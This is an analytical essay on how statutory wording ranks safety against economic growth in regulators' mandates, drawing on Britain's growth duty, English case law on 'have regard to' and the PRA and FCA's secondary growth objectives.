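# How to write a regulator's mandate so that safety comes before growth

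## How a law tells a regulator which goal comes first

A regulator is a public body with legal powers over an activity such as selling medicines or running a railway. Its mandate, set by law, has several parts. Functions are its specific tasks and powers, such as granting licences, writing rules and ordering a plant to halt. Duties are what it must do or consider when it uses those powers. Objectives are the results it must pursue. According to *Time is money* (2026), a report on regulators and growth by the UK House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee, legislation usually confers the functions and then adds duties or objectives to steer their use.

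The steering matters because functions alone give a regulator little guidance. An inspector with the power to close a factory must still judge when the danger justifies the lost output. Most mandates also contain more than one goal, and the same committee had already concluded in 2024 that some British regulators had too many, "without a clear sense of priority". Governments that set up bodies to oversee frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, face the same drafting problem.

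Safety and growth conflict in a regulator's ordinary work. In licensing, six more months of tests may reveal a fault but will delay the sale. Businesses told the committee that slow decisions raised their financing costs and that some firms launched products abroad instead. For rule-making, *Regulating for growth* (2026), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, gives the example of mortgages, where looser affordability standards help more people buy a home but also lead to more repossessions. The conflict is sharpest in enforcement. According to draft guidance quoted in *The regulators' growth duty*, by the law firm Ashfords, some enforcement actions "can be particularly damaging to growth", including stopping a business from operating, which is also what a safety regulator would do if it feared an accident.

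A regulator doesn't need its goals ranked where it can serve both. Dan Corry, who reviewed environmental regulation for the British government, told the committee that talk of trade-offs is often "zero-sum" thinking, since better processes can serve both goals over the medium term. He is probably right about much of a regulator's work. Where the goals do conflict, Corry thought that politicians would rather leave the hard choices to the regulator, which he called "a recipe for confusion and chaos". The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, gives similar advice about economic regulators that acquire environmental goals. It says that governments or legislators should settle the objectives, and that regulators need guidance on priorities and trade-offs.

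### Five forms of wording

Lawmakers can relate safety and growth in roughly five ways, listed here from least to most protective of safety. The sample clauses are invented.

A duty to have regard to something requires the regulator to consider it when making decisions, but not to achieve it. The wording "The regulator must have regard to safety and to economic growth" doesn't rank one goal above the other. Britain's growth duty, in section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015, is a duty of this kind, requiring regulators to have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth.

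A secondary objective ranks safety above growth more clearly than a have-regard duty does. If the law says "The regulator must secure safety and, so far as is compatible with that, promote growth", the regulator can pursue growth only in ways that also serve safety. But this wording also creates a stronger push towards growth, because the regulator must try to achieve it, whereas a have-regard duty only requires the regulator to consider it.

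A priority clause directly settles conflicts between safety and growth, with wording such as "where these duties conflict, the duty to protect safety prevails". Katie Pettifer, chief executive of Britain's Food Standards Agency, told the Lords committee that her agency has an "overriding statutory objective to protect public health". The weakness of such a clause is that it applies only once somebody concludes that a conflict exists. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, told the same committee that growth complements his office's other responsibilities. A safety regulator whose leaders saw growth that way might go for years without applying its priority clause.

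A safety floor, which requires no such finding, sets a minimum level of safety that an activity must meet before the regulator may weigh anything else. Above the floor, the regulator can still trade safety for growth, so a low floor may well protect people less than a priority clause that the regulator takes seriously. Ranking floors near the top of the scale assumes that lawmakers set them high enough to matter.

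Lawmakers can also leave growth out of the mandate. This is the strongest form, provided no other Act brings growth back in. The British government has named 17 regulators as key to growth. In the committee's table, 11 of them fall under the general growth duty, two (the main financial regulators) have a secondary growth objective and four have no formal growth duty. The 11 include the Health and Safety Executive, which polices workplace dangers, and the Food Standards Agency, even though it has an overriding objective. A drafter who wants to keep growth out therefore also needs a provision exempting the regulator, or some of its functions, from the general duty.

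### One choice under three decision rules

This example, with invented numbers, shows how much the choice of form matters. Suppose a regulator must approve one of three plant designs and values the harm from an accident, including deaths and damage, at £1,000bn. The expected yearly loss is that value multiplied by the probability of an accident each year.

| Design | Yearly accident risk | Yearly gain | Expected yearly loss | Gain minus loss |
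|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | £1bn | £0.1bn | £0.9bn |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | £5bn | £1bn | £4bn |
| C | 1 in 11,000 | £0.1bn | £0.091bn | £0.009bn |

A regulator that weighs the goals against each other approves the design with the largest figure in the last column, which is B, the most dangerous of the three. That result depends on the price the regulator puts on an accident. B scores highest up to a price of about £4,444bn, A from there to £99,000bn, and C above that. A have-regard duty lets the regulator set the price, so it largely lets the regulator decide which design to approve.

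With a safety floor of 1 in 5,000, and growth deciding among the designs that meet it, B fails because its risk is five times the limit. A and C both pass, and the regulator approves A because it brings the larger gain. Nobody has to put a price on an accident. People would instead argue about where to set the floor, since at 1 in 1,000 B would qualify again, and at 1 in 10,500 only C would.

Lexical priority is a strict ranking in which any gain on the first goal, however small, outweighs every gain on the second. It selects C. Compared with A, society gives up £0.9bn a year to cut the yearly risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 11,000. That reduction of 1 in 110,000 is worth about £9m at the stated price, and probably no real risk assessment could detect it. If the regulator may also refuse all three designs, at no risk and no gain, lexical priority always selects refusal.

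Read literally, a priority clause comes close to this last rule, which is a reason to expect regulators and judges to read it less literally, perhaps as covering only significant losses of safety. A secondary objective is ambiguous in the same way. If growth is "compatible" with safety only when it adds no risk at all, the regulator chooses C; if it is compatible whenever the design is safe enough, the regulator chooses A. A drafter who wants a particular result has to say so in the law.

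### How the wording reaches a court

In England, a dispute about a mandate usually reaches court through judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted within the law, not whether its decision was wise. Some statutes provide their own route to court, with much the same tests. The claimant in a judicial review needs a sufficient interest in the matter. People on either side of a decision can have one, and companies also sue when a decision goes against them. In *Howell v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* (2015), a Court of Appeal case, the claimant lived 500 metres from the site of a planned wind turbine. In *Barnwell Manor Wind Energy Limited v East Northamptonshire District Council* (2014), also in the Court of Appeal, a council and two heritage bodies had challenged the permission for a wind farm.

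The judge asks whether the body had the power it used, read its statute correctly and followed a fair procedure. The body must also have considered everything the law required it to consider and ignored what the law made irrelevant. Beyond that, the judge can reject a decision only for irrationality, which means it was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. If the claimant wins, the court normally quashes the decision. The body must then decide again, and it may lawfully reach the same result if it avoids the original error.

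The leading case on how much weight a decision-maker must give a consideration is *Tesco Stores v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1995), from the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. Tesco wanted to build a superstore in Witney and offered to pay for a new link road. Planning law required the minister to have regard to all "material considerations". He considered the offer, thought its connection with the store tenuous, and gave it little weight. Tesco argued unsuccessfully that he had failed to have regard to it. According to the property journal Estates Gazette, the ruling means that the courts decide which considerations are relevant and the decision-maker decides how much weight to give each one. Lord Hoffmann added that the decision-maker may give a relevant consideration no weight at all, as long as doing so is not irrational.

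A regulator that must "have regard to" safety can record the danger, discuss it honestly and still approve the project. Likewise, a regulator that must have regard to growth can consider it and then give it no weight. The House of Lords took the same view of weight in a Scottish case, *City of Edinburgh Council v Secretary of State for Scotland* (1997), and the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *Judicial guidance on the term have regard to* reports a similar reading by Irish judges.

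*Howell* shows how little the phrase "have regard to" adds. The statute required public bodies to have regard to the purpose of conserving the natural beauty of the Broads, a protected wetland in eastern England. Mr Howell's lawyers argued that this created a presumption against harm. The Court of Appeal called that a "wholly unnecessary gloss on the statute". The planning inspector had to consider the purpose, and his decision letter showed that he had. Parliament has since amended the section. Under *General duty of public bodies etc* (2023), a public body "must seek to further" the purposes, so considering them is no longer enough.

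Other small changes in wording have given different amounts of protection. English environmental law requires ministers to have "due regard" to a policy statement on environmental principles, and the official watchdog, the Office for Environmental Protection, has argued that Parliament chose "due" deliberately to strengthen the duty. According to the Estates Gazette, the judge who first heard a challenge to a 2023 ministerial statement on energy standards for new buildings required rigorous consideration of the principles but let the minister decide how much weight to give them. So "due regard" seems to give a claimant only closer scrutiny of the reasoning. Guidance on equality duties reproduced by the Equality Commission for Northern Ireland likewise leaves the decision-maker to weigh competing factors, including economic ones.

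A duty to have "special regard" to a goal goes further. In *Barnwell Manor* the statute required decision-makers to have special regard to the desirability of preserving the settings of listed buildings, which are legally protected for their historic interest. The inspector found less than substantial harm to those settings and decided that the benefits of renewable energy outweighed it. The Court of Appeal accepted the general principle in *Tesco*, on which the developer relied, but held that Parliament can fix the weight a factor must receive. The harm had to be given "considerable importance and weight", and the inspector's letter did not show that it had been, so the permission stayed quashed. Another provision supported this reading by making the power to grant permission subject to the listed-buildings duty. The court did not say that preserving heritage must prevail over other considerations.

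Leaving a goal out of a statute can also have legal force, because a public body may not base a decision on irrelevant considerations. In *Sainsbury's Supermarkets Ltd v Wolverhampton City Council* (2010), a council planned to take Sainsbury's land by compulsory purchase for a Tesco store, and Tesco had promised to help fund the restoration of a building elsewhere. The Supreme Court held by four to three that the council could not lawfully let that unrelated promise affect its decision. If a statute makes growth irrelevant to a safety decision, a regulator that considers growth anyway can be challenged on the same ground. The challenge is weaker if the statute just doesn't mention growth, because a judge then has to work out from the rest of the statute whether growth is relevant.

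Nearly all of these cases come from planning law, so applying them to safety regulators is an inference, though there is little reason to expect judges to be more willing to overrule officials on accident probabilities than on landscapes. A numerical safety limit would be the easiest kind of priority for judges to enforce. If the limit is 1 in 5,000 and the regulator itself estimates a design's accident risk at 1 in 1,000, approving the design is plainly unlawful. But the regulator makes that estimate, and a court would hesitate to substitute its own.

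### Wording that works without a lawsuit

Most of a regulator's decisions never come before a judge, so a phrase that is nearly useless to a claimant may still change what officials do day to day. For example, 71% of the 56 regulators that answered the National Audit Office's survey reported specific actions to implement the growth duty, such as adding growth to their impact assessments or making it more prominent in decisions. The auditors did not check these self-reported actions and could not tell whether growth had risen as a result. The survey is decent evidence that the duty changed procedure, but weak evidence that it changed anything else. A technology trade body told the Lords committee that regulators could simply describe whatever they would have decided anyway as good for growth.

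The wording of a duty also helps officials defend their decisions. Ministers told the committee that a clearer growth duty would help to show that choices in favour of growth are "legally defensible". They put even more stress on strategic steers, which are formal statements of the priorities that ministers want a regulator to follow. The UK government's *Regulation action plan progress report* (2026) promises a bill that would combine a stronger growth duty with statutory steers and new reporting requirements. If nobody litigates the safety clause, the regulator's managers might then give it less weight than the steer, which they would have to answer for every year.

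Safety wording can also shape how a regulator behaves. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and social care in England, told the committee that it had "prioritised safety above all else" in line with its legislative duties. But regulators also tend towards caution out of habit and because, as the committee observed, they are more likely to be blamed for failures than praised for supporting investment, so it is hard to say how much of their caution comes from statute. Lawrence Tallon, who runs Britain's medicines regulator, expected that changes to the growth duty would not "massively change" his agency's work, because he thought its mission already supported growth.

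## Britain's growth duty: economic growth as a factor to consider

Britain's growth duty is a have-regard duty, the weakest of the five forms, but it covers dozens of regulators, many of which exist mainly to protect people. Section 108 of the *Deregulation Act 2015*, which creates the duty, doesn't mention safety and has no rule for conflicts between safety and growth. Parliament had not changed the wording as of 26 August 2026.

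Under the second subsection, a regulator must, "in particular", consider how important it is for growth that it acts only when it needs to and that any action is proportionate. Both points favour restraint. A regulator might also promote growth by intervening more, for instance by forcing one firm to fix a fault that was frightening customers away from a whole industry, but it would have to rely on the general words of the first subsection. The regulator also only has to consider restraint. An inspector who thinks carefully about whether to close a factory, and then closes it unnecessarily, may breach other laws but has probably complied with section 108.

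### Which functions the duty covers

Section 109 of the Act lets a minister specify by order which functions the growth duty covers, and the Act itself doesn't name any regulators. The minister must first consult the bodies concerned, and both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft of the order. According to the National Audit Office, the government proposed a list of 57 regulators in March 2013, revised it in late 2014 and made the order in March 2017, two years after Parliament passed the Act. The growth duty therefore doesn't normally apply to a new regulator until a minister names its functions.

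Ministers may not apply the duty to functions on devolved matters in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. Under section 111, neither prosecuting nor conducting a civil case counts as a regulatory function. The *Economic Growth (Regulatory Functions) Order 2017* also excludes making subordinate legislation, the legally binding rules that ministers or public bodies make under an Act. Local authorities, which do much of the country's food hygiene inspection, fall outside the duty because the order doesn't specify their functions.

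Suppose an inspector finds a dangerous machine in a workshop. The growth duty applies when the inspector orders the owner to stop using it, because that is enforcement. On the government's interpretation, the duty also applies to the decision to refer the owner to a prosecutor. It doesn't apply to the prosecutor's decision to bring charges, presumably so that offenders can't escape trial because of their contribution to the economy. It also doesn't apply when a minister makes regulations setting a safety limit for such machines, although it does apply when an inspector enforces that limit.

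An exemption like this removes the duty to consider growth but doesn't forbid considering it. The minister who set the limit could lawfully consider its cost to industry unless the Act conferring the power ruled that out. To keep growth out of a safety decision, a drafter therefore needs both the exemption and a provision in the regulator's own statute that bars it from considering growth.

Exemptions that depend on a minister's list are also easy to undo. The original proposals were aimed mainly at regulators in areas such as safety and standards, and the 2017 Order left out Ofcom, Ofgem and Ofwat, which regulate communications, energy and water. The government consulted on adding them in July 2023 and added them by a second order in May 2024, without a new Act. It still left out some functions, including the competition powers that the three share with the Competition and Markets Authority.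 A legislature that wanted a lasting exemption could write it into the Act, as section 109 does for devolved matters by providing that an order "may not specify" the function. Ministers would then need Parliament to pass an amending Act to remove the exemption.

It has also become hard to tell from the list which regulators the duty covers. Since 2017 the government has abolished some of the regulators on it and moved the functions of others. When the auditors asked the Department for Business and Trade which bodies the duty covered, it named 62. Ten of those bodies replied that the duty didn't apply to them, and one no longer existed. The department agreed with two of the objections and left eight unresolved. Section 108 is probably doing little to make those eight regulators consider growth.

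### "Necessary protections" in the 2024 guidance

Section 110 allows ministers to issue guidance on the duty, and regulators must have regard to that guidance. Both Houses have to approve it, so it has more parliamentary backing than most ministerial advice. The current version, the UK government's *Growth Duty* (2024), states that the duty's purpose is not to pursue growth "at the expense of necessary protections", and that the duty doesn't excuse a failure to comply with other duties.

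The reassurance depends on the word "necessary", and hardly anyone proposes to abolish a protection they believe is necessary. Regulators and businesses argue about margins, such as whether a plant needs a second backup pump or a trial needs another hundred patients. Someone who thinks a margin is excessive can accept the guidance in full and still argue for reducing it. The guidance also doesn't rank safety above growth. It accepts that a regulator may consider growth and conclude that other duties "may take precedence", and it leaves the balancing to regulators as independent experts. A regulator can cite this passage to defend putting safety first, but the passage doesn't require it to do so.

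The guidance goes further than the Act in places. Under section 108, regulators must consider the importance of necessary and proportionate action, whereas in the government's summary they are to "ensure" that their action is both. The guidance also twice uses "due regard", a stronger phrase that is not in section 108. Regulators may depart from the guidance if they properly conclude that other considerations outweigh it, but they should record why.

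The guidance also defines growth broadly, as growth across the whole British economy in the medium to long term, and lists seven "drivers" of it, including innovation, competition, skills and environmental sustainability. Both cautious and bolder regulators can use this breadth to justify their decisions. The government argues that protections make consumers confident enough to try new products, so a regulator could defend a strict rule by arguing that one bad accident would set an industry back for years. According to the guidance, the duty also lets a regulator choose "a more innovative or trade-friendly option which would otherwise have been discounted".

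The most important legal effect of the growth duty in section 108 is probably to confirm that regulators may consider growth when exercising any function the section covers. Public bodies may not act on irrelevant considerations, so a safety regulator whose own statute mentions only safety might once have doubted whether it could consider growth at all. For such a regulator, even the weakest growth wording makes lawful some decisions that a court might otherwise have quashed.

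### What judges expect a regulator to have considered

Courts let a public body decide how much weight to give a consideration, but they examine whether the body really considered it. Much of the case law concerns equality legislation, which requires public bodies to have due regard to aims such as eliminating discrimination.

In *Hurley and Moore* (2012), two students challenged the regulations that let English universities charge up to £9,000 a year. The High Court held that a minister must give the statutory aims a proper and conscientious focus, but that judges could not then intervene just because they would have given equality more weight. It found that the minister had not given the equality duties rigorous enough attention across the whole package of reforms. It declared that he had fallen short but declined to quash the regulations.

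In *Bracking* (2013), disabled people who received money from the Independent Living Fund challenged the government's decision to close it. The Court of Appeal held that the minister had to consider the equality duty in substance, with rigour and an open mind. It found too little evidence that officials had told her how severely the closure would affect people, and it quashed the decision. The government reconsidered with better briefing, again decided to close the fund, and did so in 2015. A second legal challenge failed.

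*Friends of the Earth v Heathrow Airport* (2020) is closer to the growth duty. The planning statute required the minister to have regard to "the desirability of" mitigating climate change, which is nearly the wording of section 108. Campaigners argued that he had not properly considered the Paris climate agreement before supporting a third runway. The Supreme Court held that he had considered it sufficiently through Britain's own carbon targets and that he could decide how much weight to give it.

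Section 108 omits the word "due" before "regard", so a court might ask for less rigour than in the equality cases. A company complaining that a regulator ignored growth would have a good case if the file contained nothing on the subject, but a poor one if officials had estimated the cost to the company, considered whether a milder step would be enough and explained why it wouldn't. Someone who thinks the regulator gave growth too much weight would get just as little help from the law. They would need to show that the regulator broke some other duty or that its decision was irrational.

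### What regulators did with the duty

A regulator can satisfy the duty by keeping good records, so the duty's effect depends largely on what regulators choose to do. The best evidence of what they have done is a National Audit Office survey. The auditors tested the questions with four regulators and sent the survey to 61 bodies in July 2025. Of the 56 that replied (92%), 40 (71%) reported acting on the duty. The auditors then asked those 40 what they had done differently.

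| Reported change | Share of the 40 regulators |
|---|---|
| Discussed the duty at board level | 60% |
| Changed governance arrangements | 38% |
| Changed decision-making criteria or internal reporting | 35% |
| Started a new activity | 35% |
| Introduced training | 35% |
| Reported externally on the duty | 33% |
| Set up a new team | 15% |
| Changed regulatory decisions | 13% |
| Stopped an activity | 8% |

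Only about five regulators reported that the duty had changed their regulatory decisions. That may understate its effect, since 14 or so had changed their criteria or internal reporting, and new criteria can alter decisions without anyone attributing the change to the duty. Ofgem told the auditors that the duty had contributed to its decision to speed up £28bn of investment in the electricity grid. Just over half of the 40 found having the duty in legislation helpful. But the survey came a few months after ministers published an action plan telling regulators to support growth, so some of what regulators credited to the duty may have been a response to that pressure.

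The government can't fill the gap because it hardly monitored the duty. The Enterprise Act 2016 provided for a new section 110A of the 2015 Act, which would let ministers require annual reports from regulators. Ministers never brought the power into force, and the section still doesn't appear in the official text of the 2015 Act. The department did no monitoring between 2017 and 2023. When it introduced a voluntary reporting form in 2024, 18 of the 60 regulators it considered subject to the duty returned a complete form. Parliament also showed little interest. Regulators made 1,084 appearances before select committees between 2013 and December 2025, and the growth duty came up in four hearings.

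A duty to have regard to safety would use the same kind of wording, and it could be overlooked as easily as the growth duty was if regulators didn't have to report on it and no official asked about it.

The auditors also found that ministers had told regulators to be less risk-averse without asking departments how much more risk they would accept. A regulator that loosens a safety rule must then guess how much harm ministers would defend in public. The Public Accounts Committee, a committee of MPs that examines government spending, also concluded that the two departments in charge of the wider programme lacked a "robust plan" to cut the cost of regulation to business, according to Civil Service World's *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver growth through regulatory reform* (2026).

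### The Regulating for Growth Bill

In May 2026 the government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill. Half of it concerns regulatory sandboxes, which relax existing rules so that firms can test new products under supervision. The other half would strengthen the growth duty. *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) and the UK government's July progress report describe the new duty without giving the text of the clause, and their descriptions differ in ways that would matter in law.

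| Document | What regulators must do about growth | How growth relates to protection |
|---|---|---|
| *Deregulation Act 2015*, section 108 | "have regard to the desirability of promoting" it | No provision |
| UK government, guidance, May 2024 | Give it "appropriate consideration" | Not "at the expense of necessary protections" |
| Prime Minister's Office, May 2026 | "prioritise" it | "without undermining" core functions |
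| UK government, July 2026 | "actively support" it | "alongside" core responsibilities |

A duty to "actively support" growth would require regulators to act, so documenting careful reasoning would no longer be enough. Parliament made a similar change to the duty on the Norfolk and Suffolk Broads when it replaced "have regard to" with "seek to further". "Alongside" leaves the two goals unranked. "Without undermining" sounds like a limit on growth, and a court could enforce it if the Bill contained those words, but it has the same ambiguity as "compatible" in a secondary objective. For example, letting a chemical store stand slightly closer to houses adds risk, but may not undermine safety if the store still meets the required standard.

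In its notes, the government promises a mandate to "prioritise growth" and, on the next page, says that regulators "must continue to prioritise their core duties", but it doesn't settle which prevails when the two conflict. The charitable reading is that ministers want growth to rank higher than it does now but still below safety. If so, the Bill should include a priority clause stating that core duties prevail in a conflict.

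Ministers would also gain a statutory power to issue strategic steers defining what growth means for each regulator. Regulators have already agreed similar "Growth Goals" with the government without legislation. Ministers have also reviewed the performance of every key regulator and now intend to do so twice a year. A statutory steer would be harder to ignore, and the Bill would add reporting requirements, which would remedy the neglect the auditors described.

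According to the July report, the tailored steers would replace the "one-size-fits-all guidance". The promise about "necessary protections" is in that guidance, not in the Act, so it would be lost unless the Bill or each steer repeated it. Parliament might also lose influence, because both Houses have to approve guidance under section 110, and it is unclear from the published descriptions whether they would approve steers. A drafter could address both problems by putting the protection in the Act and providing that a steer has no effect so far as it conflicts with the regulator's safety duties.

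### The case for pushing harder, and the objections

The best argument for the Bill is that regulators are too cautious and that ministers have left them to take the blame for taking risks. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee warned that unclear guidance, legal restrictions and competing duties might stop regulators from supporting growth and so drive investment abroad. In a press release reproduced by WiredGov as *"Time to act" if regulation is going to help deliver growth* (2026), the committee asked the government to provide "political cover" where it wants a regulator to accept more risk. Its chair, Baroness Hayter, said that the government must decide how much risk the public should face. Her point supports clear steers from government more than a stronger duty. If the new duty only gives growth more weight in an unranked list, regulators will still have to decide how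 much safety to give up.

In *Taming Leviathan* (2026), John Kingman, a former senior Treasury official, and Shriti Vadera, a former business minister, argue that rules pile up because departments face constant pressure to regulate, while the costs fall on businesses, consumers and public services instead of on the departments' own budgets. They cite survey figures suggesting that the smallest firms spend about eighteen times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized ones. They want the government to measure the full cost of regulation, including the cost of meeting substantive requirements as well as paperwork, and to keep the total from rising over this Parliament.

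If Kingman and Vadera are right about the cause, the growth duty applies to the wrong people. It covers regulators carrying out their functions, but the 2017 Order excludes the making of subordinate legislation, which is how ministers add many of the rules that Kingman and Vadera complain about. A limit on the total cost of regulation would affect those ministers directly. If safety rules counted towards the limit, it could also threaten safety more than section 108 does, because a department that needed a new safety rule might have to find an old one to repeal.

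The Health and Safety Executive is the hardest case. The government named it, along with the Environment Agency and Natural England, as an example of the regulators that would receive the stronger mandate. The objection is that its decisions concern deaths and injuries at work, and that a company can say exactly what a delay cost it, but nobody can identify the worker who would have died if the regulator had moved faster. Requiring the regulator to report on growth but not on lost safety would make this imbalance worse. The government can reply that it has promised not to undermine core objectives "on safety or the environment".

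The growth work planned for the Executive is mostly harmless. It is due to publish guidance on how safety law applies to AI and robotics, and to update its rules for hydrogen, carbon capture and fusion. Clear rules can help firms without making anyone less safe. But a regulator doesn't need a stronger duty to do such work, and the Executive has committed to do it under the existing one. The new wording would make a difference only where growth and safety conflict, which is where the Executive should be most reluctant to change its position.

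Others doubt that another duty will achieve much. The auditors counted at least ten cross-government schemes since 2005 to reduce the cost of regulation, and found that neither department had formally evaluated why some worked better than others. A regulator might soon have to reconcile its own statute with a growth duty, a steer, a set of Growth Goals and a ministerial review. Each addition gives a losing party another document to cite and officials another to address in writing before they can decide, which tends to slow regulators down when the aim is to make them faster.

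Long Finance's *The Regulating For Growth Bill* raises a different doubt, about whether steers could deal with anything except growth. Its author had proposed wide powers to amend regulators' duties, enforcement powers and appeal arrangements without a new Act each time, but he finds that only the power over strategic priorities survived, in limited form. If steers may concern only growth, ministers could not use one to tell a regulator to be more careful after an accident.

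The Bill's future became less certain after Andy Burnham replaced the prime minister who had announced it. In September 2026 his Chancellor, John Healey, promised that the sandbox powers would be ready to use in 2027. HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) says the Bill will deliver these powers, but its description of the Bill covers sandboxes and not the growth duty. In November the law firm Travers Smith reported in *UK Competition Reform Not A Priority For Burnham* (2026) that the Competition Reform Bill, from the same King's Speech, appeared to have lost its place in the government's plans.

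It is therefore unclear whether the stronger duty will become law, and in what words. Steers may have better prospects than the duty. In *CBI Keynote Speech* (2026), Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, said that one of the prime minister's explanations for Britain's problems was that politicians had "outsourced" accountability to unelected regulators. A government that believes this has a reason to want formal powers to direct regulators, whether or not it wants them to give growth more weight.

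## British financial regulators: growth as a secondary objective

Two British regulators must pursue growth as well as consider it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks and insurers so that they don't fail in ways that damage the financial system. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. Since 29 August 2023, both have had a growth objective that ranks below their main ones. They are a hard test of such a ranking because ministers badly want the financial industry to grow, and a serious mistake by its regulators can cause a recession.

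### The Financial Services Authority and competitiveness

Their predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, had a weaker duty on competitiveness. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gave it objectives such as market confidence and consumer protection, and required it only to have regard to other matters, including the desirability of maintaining the United Kingdom's competitive position.

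In 2007 and 2008 the government had to rescue several large banks that the Financial Services Authority supervised. When the Treasury planned the authority's replacement in 2010, it partly blamed excessive concern for competitiveness. The Financial Services Act 2012 split the work between the PRA and the FCA and dropped the competitiveness duty. Andrew Bailey, then head of the FCA and now Governor of the Bank of England, said in 2019 that the old authority had been required to consider competitiveness "and it didn't end well". The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Future of financial services regulation* (2022) quotes the remark in its account of the opposition to a new duty.

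It is hard to tell how much the wording contributed to the failure. Banks also failed in countries whose regulators had different mandates. The authority's 2011 report on the collapse of the Royal Bank of Scotland described sustained political pressure for a "light touch" and for attention to London's competitive position. A regulator facing that pressure might have been lenient under any statute, but the duty made it harder for officials to reply that London's position was outside their remit.

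The Treasury argued that Brexit made a new objective necessary. When Britain was in the EU, ministers could bring up growth and competitiveness as they negotiated European financial rules. Once British regulators wrote the detailed rules themselves, the Treasury said, their mandates had to cover both. The regulators already had to consider sustainable growth as one of eight regulatory principles, so the question was how much more weight their mandates should give it.

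Insurers wanted growth to be a primary objective. Huw Evans, who led their trade association, complained that regulators "will always put primary objectives above secondary ones". Vicky Saporta, a senior PRA official, told MPs that a primary growth objective "would be a clear risk" because it would create a trade-off with financial stability. At the same session, the FCA raised the problem of balancing consumer protection against lower costs for firms. Thirty-seven civil society organisations opposed even a secondary objective, and 58 economists called a competitiveness objective "a recipe for excessive risk-taking".

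The Treasury Committee recommended a secondary objective and rejected a primary one, which it thought would increase the pressure to trade resilience for competitiveness. Hansard's *Financial Services and Markets Bill (Second sitting)* (2022) records that Martin Taylor, a former member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, also had no objection to a secondary objective, given "a clear hierarchy of objectives". Supporters and critics of the objective both assumed that its rank would matter.

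### Section 25, phrase by phrase

Section 25 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023* makes growth secondary mostly through its opening words. The PRA must pursue growth "when discharging its general functions in a way that advances its objectives". If a proposed rule does nothing for the soundness of banks and insurers or the protection of policyholders, the growth objective doesn't apply to it.

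The FCA's secondary growth objective refers back to an older subsection, which requires the FCA to act compatibly with its strategic objective of making markets function well and to advance at least one of three operational objectives: consumer protection, market integrity and competition. This test is looser than the PRA's. A rule that increases competition but leaves consumers slightly less protected could pass it, so growth does not rank below consumer protection in every case. A drafter who wants safety to come first shouldn't put it in a list of primary objectives where advancing any one of them is enough.

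Both versions also require the regulator to advance a primary objective, but not to advance it as far as possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank has a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year. One draft rule would cut that to 1 in 200 and cost the economy £2bn. Another would cut it to 1 in 190 and cost £0.2bn. Both advance soundness, and the growth objective is a reason to choose the second, although it is slightly less safe. Section 25 therefore falls well short of lexical priority. Most people would probably want the PRA to choose the cheaper rule here, but a drafter who wants it to choose the safer one has to use stricter wording.

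Repealing a rule is harder to fit within the section. Edwin Schooling Latter, an FCA director, told the Treasury Committee that the FCA could not make a change whose only benefit was to competitiveness, and that a secondary objective would be "quite empowering" in that respect. Parliament's later wording doesn't seem to give the FCA this power, because the FCA can pursue growth only alongside a primary objective. Its general rule-making power also requires rules to serve an operational objective. Schooling Latter's colleague Sheldon Mills was closer to the final text when he called the objective "a spur to us to think about growth and competitiveness" while pursuing the primary ones, according to Hansard's *Financial Services and Markets Bill (First sitting)* (2022). But a regulator that wants to repeal an expensive rule can usually argue that the repeal also helps competition, and a court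 would be reluctant to disagree.

The label "secondary objective" confirms that growth ranks below the primary objectives, but the Act doesn't define the term or include a priority clause for conflicts. In evidence to a Lords committee, the law professor Kern Alexander suggested defining it to mean that a regulator pursues its primary objectives without imposing "unnecessary obstacles or cost" on the secondary ones. That would make the relationship clearer, but "unnecessary" would leave the same room for argument over borderline cases as "necessary protections" does in the guidance on the general growth duty. The PRA also has a secondary competition objective, which the Act doesn't rank against growth, even though helping a large British bank to compete abroad might well hurt its smaller rivals at home.

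The words "so far as reasonably possible" require the regulator to act on growth where it reasonably can. They don't place growth below stability, because the 2000 Act qualifies the primary duties in almost the same words. A drafter who wanted to rank safety further above growth could keep the qualification for growth and remove it from the safety duty.

The Treasury Committee had recommended an objective to "promote" long-term growth, but the Act uses the word "facilitating". A regulator can facilitate growth by removing obstacles to it, without marketing the City of London. The Act applies the word to both the international competitiveness of the British economy, "including in particular the financial services sector", and the economy's growth "in the medium to long term". That time frame applies only to growth. Saporta had suggested treating competitiveness as part of long-term growth,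 so that regulators wouldn't encourage a boom in financial exports that ended in a bust, but Parliament put the two side by side. A change that attracts banks to London next year therefore fits the wording even if it adds nothing to growth over a decade.

The PRA's growth objective is "subject to aligning with relevant international standards", a condition that works a little like a safety floor. The main standards for banks come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that agrees minimum levels of capital. The PRA can't rely on its growth objective to abandon those minimums. But "aligning" is looser than complying, and the section sets no deadline for doing so. The condition mattered enough to the industry that IRSG's *Response to the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee inquiry* (2024), from an industry group concerned with international regulation,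 addressed the committee's question about whether it constrained the regulators.

The objective applies to a regulator's "general functions", which are making rules and codes, issuing general guidance and setting the policy by which it takes individual decisions. The 2000 Act treats the rule-making function "as a whole", so a regulator needn't show that every rule helps growth. The objective doesn't cover decisions about one firm, such as whether to authorise or fine a bank. Under section 28, the two regulators' duty to coordinate with each other likewise leaves out the secondary objectives when a regulator proposes to use anything other than a general function. The 2023 Act requires more of regulators than the general growth duty does but covers less of their work, because the general duty applies to individual enforcement decisions. Separating general functions from individual decisions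 would suit a safety regulator, because growth could influence how it wrote its rules but its inspectors wouldn't have to consider growth when deciding whether a firm had broken one.

### Reports, "Growing pains" and the Governor's speech

Parliament took more care over reporting than it had with the general growth duty. Section 26 required each regulator to report to the Treasury twice, within 12 and 24 months, on how it had built the growth objective into its decisions and how its rules advanced that objective. After that, the FCA must explain in its ordinary annual report how, "in its opinion", it has complied.

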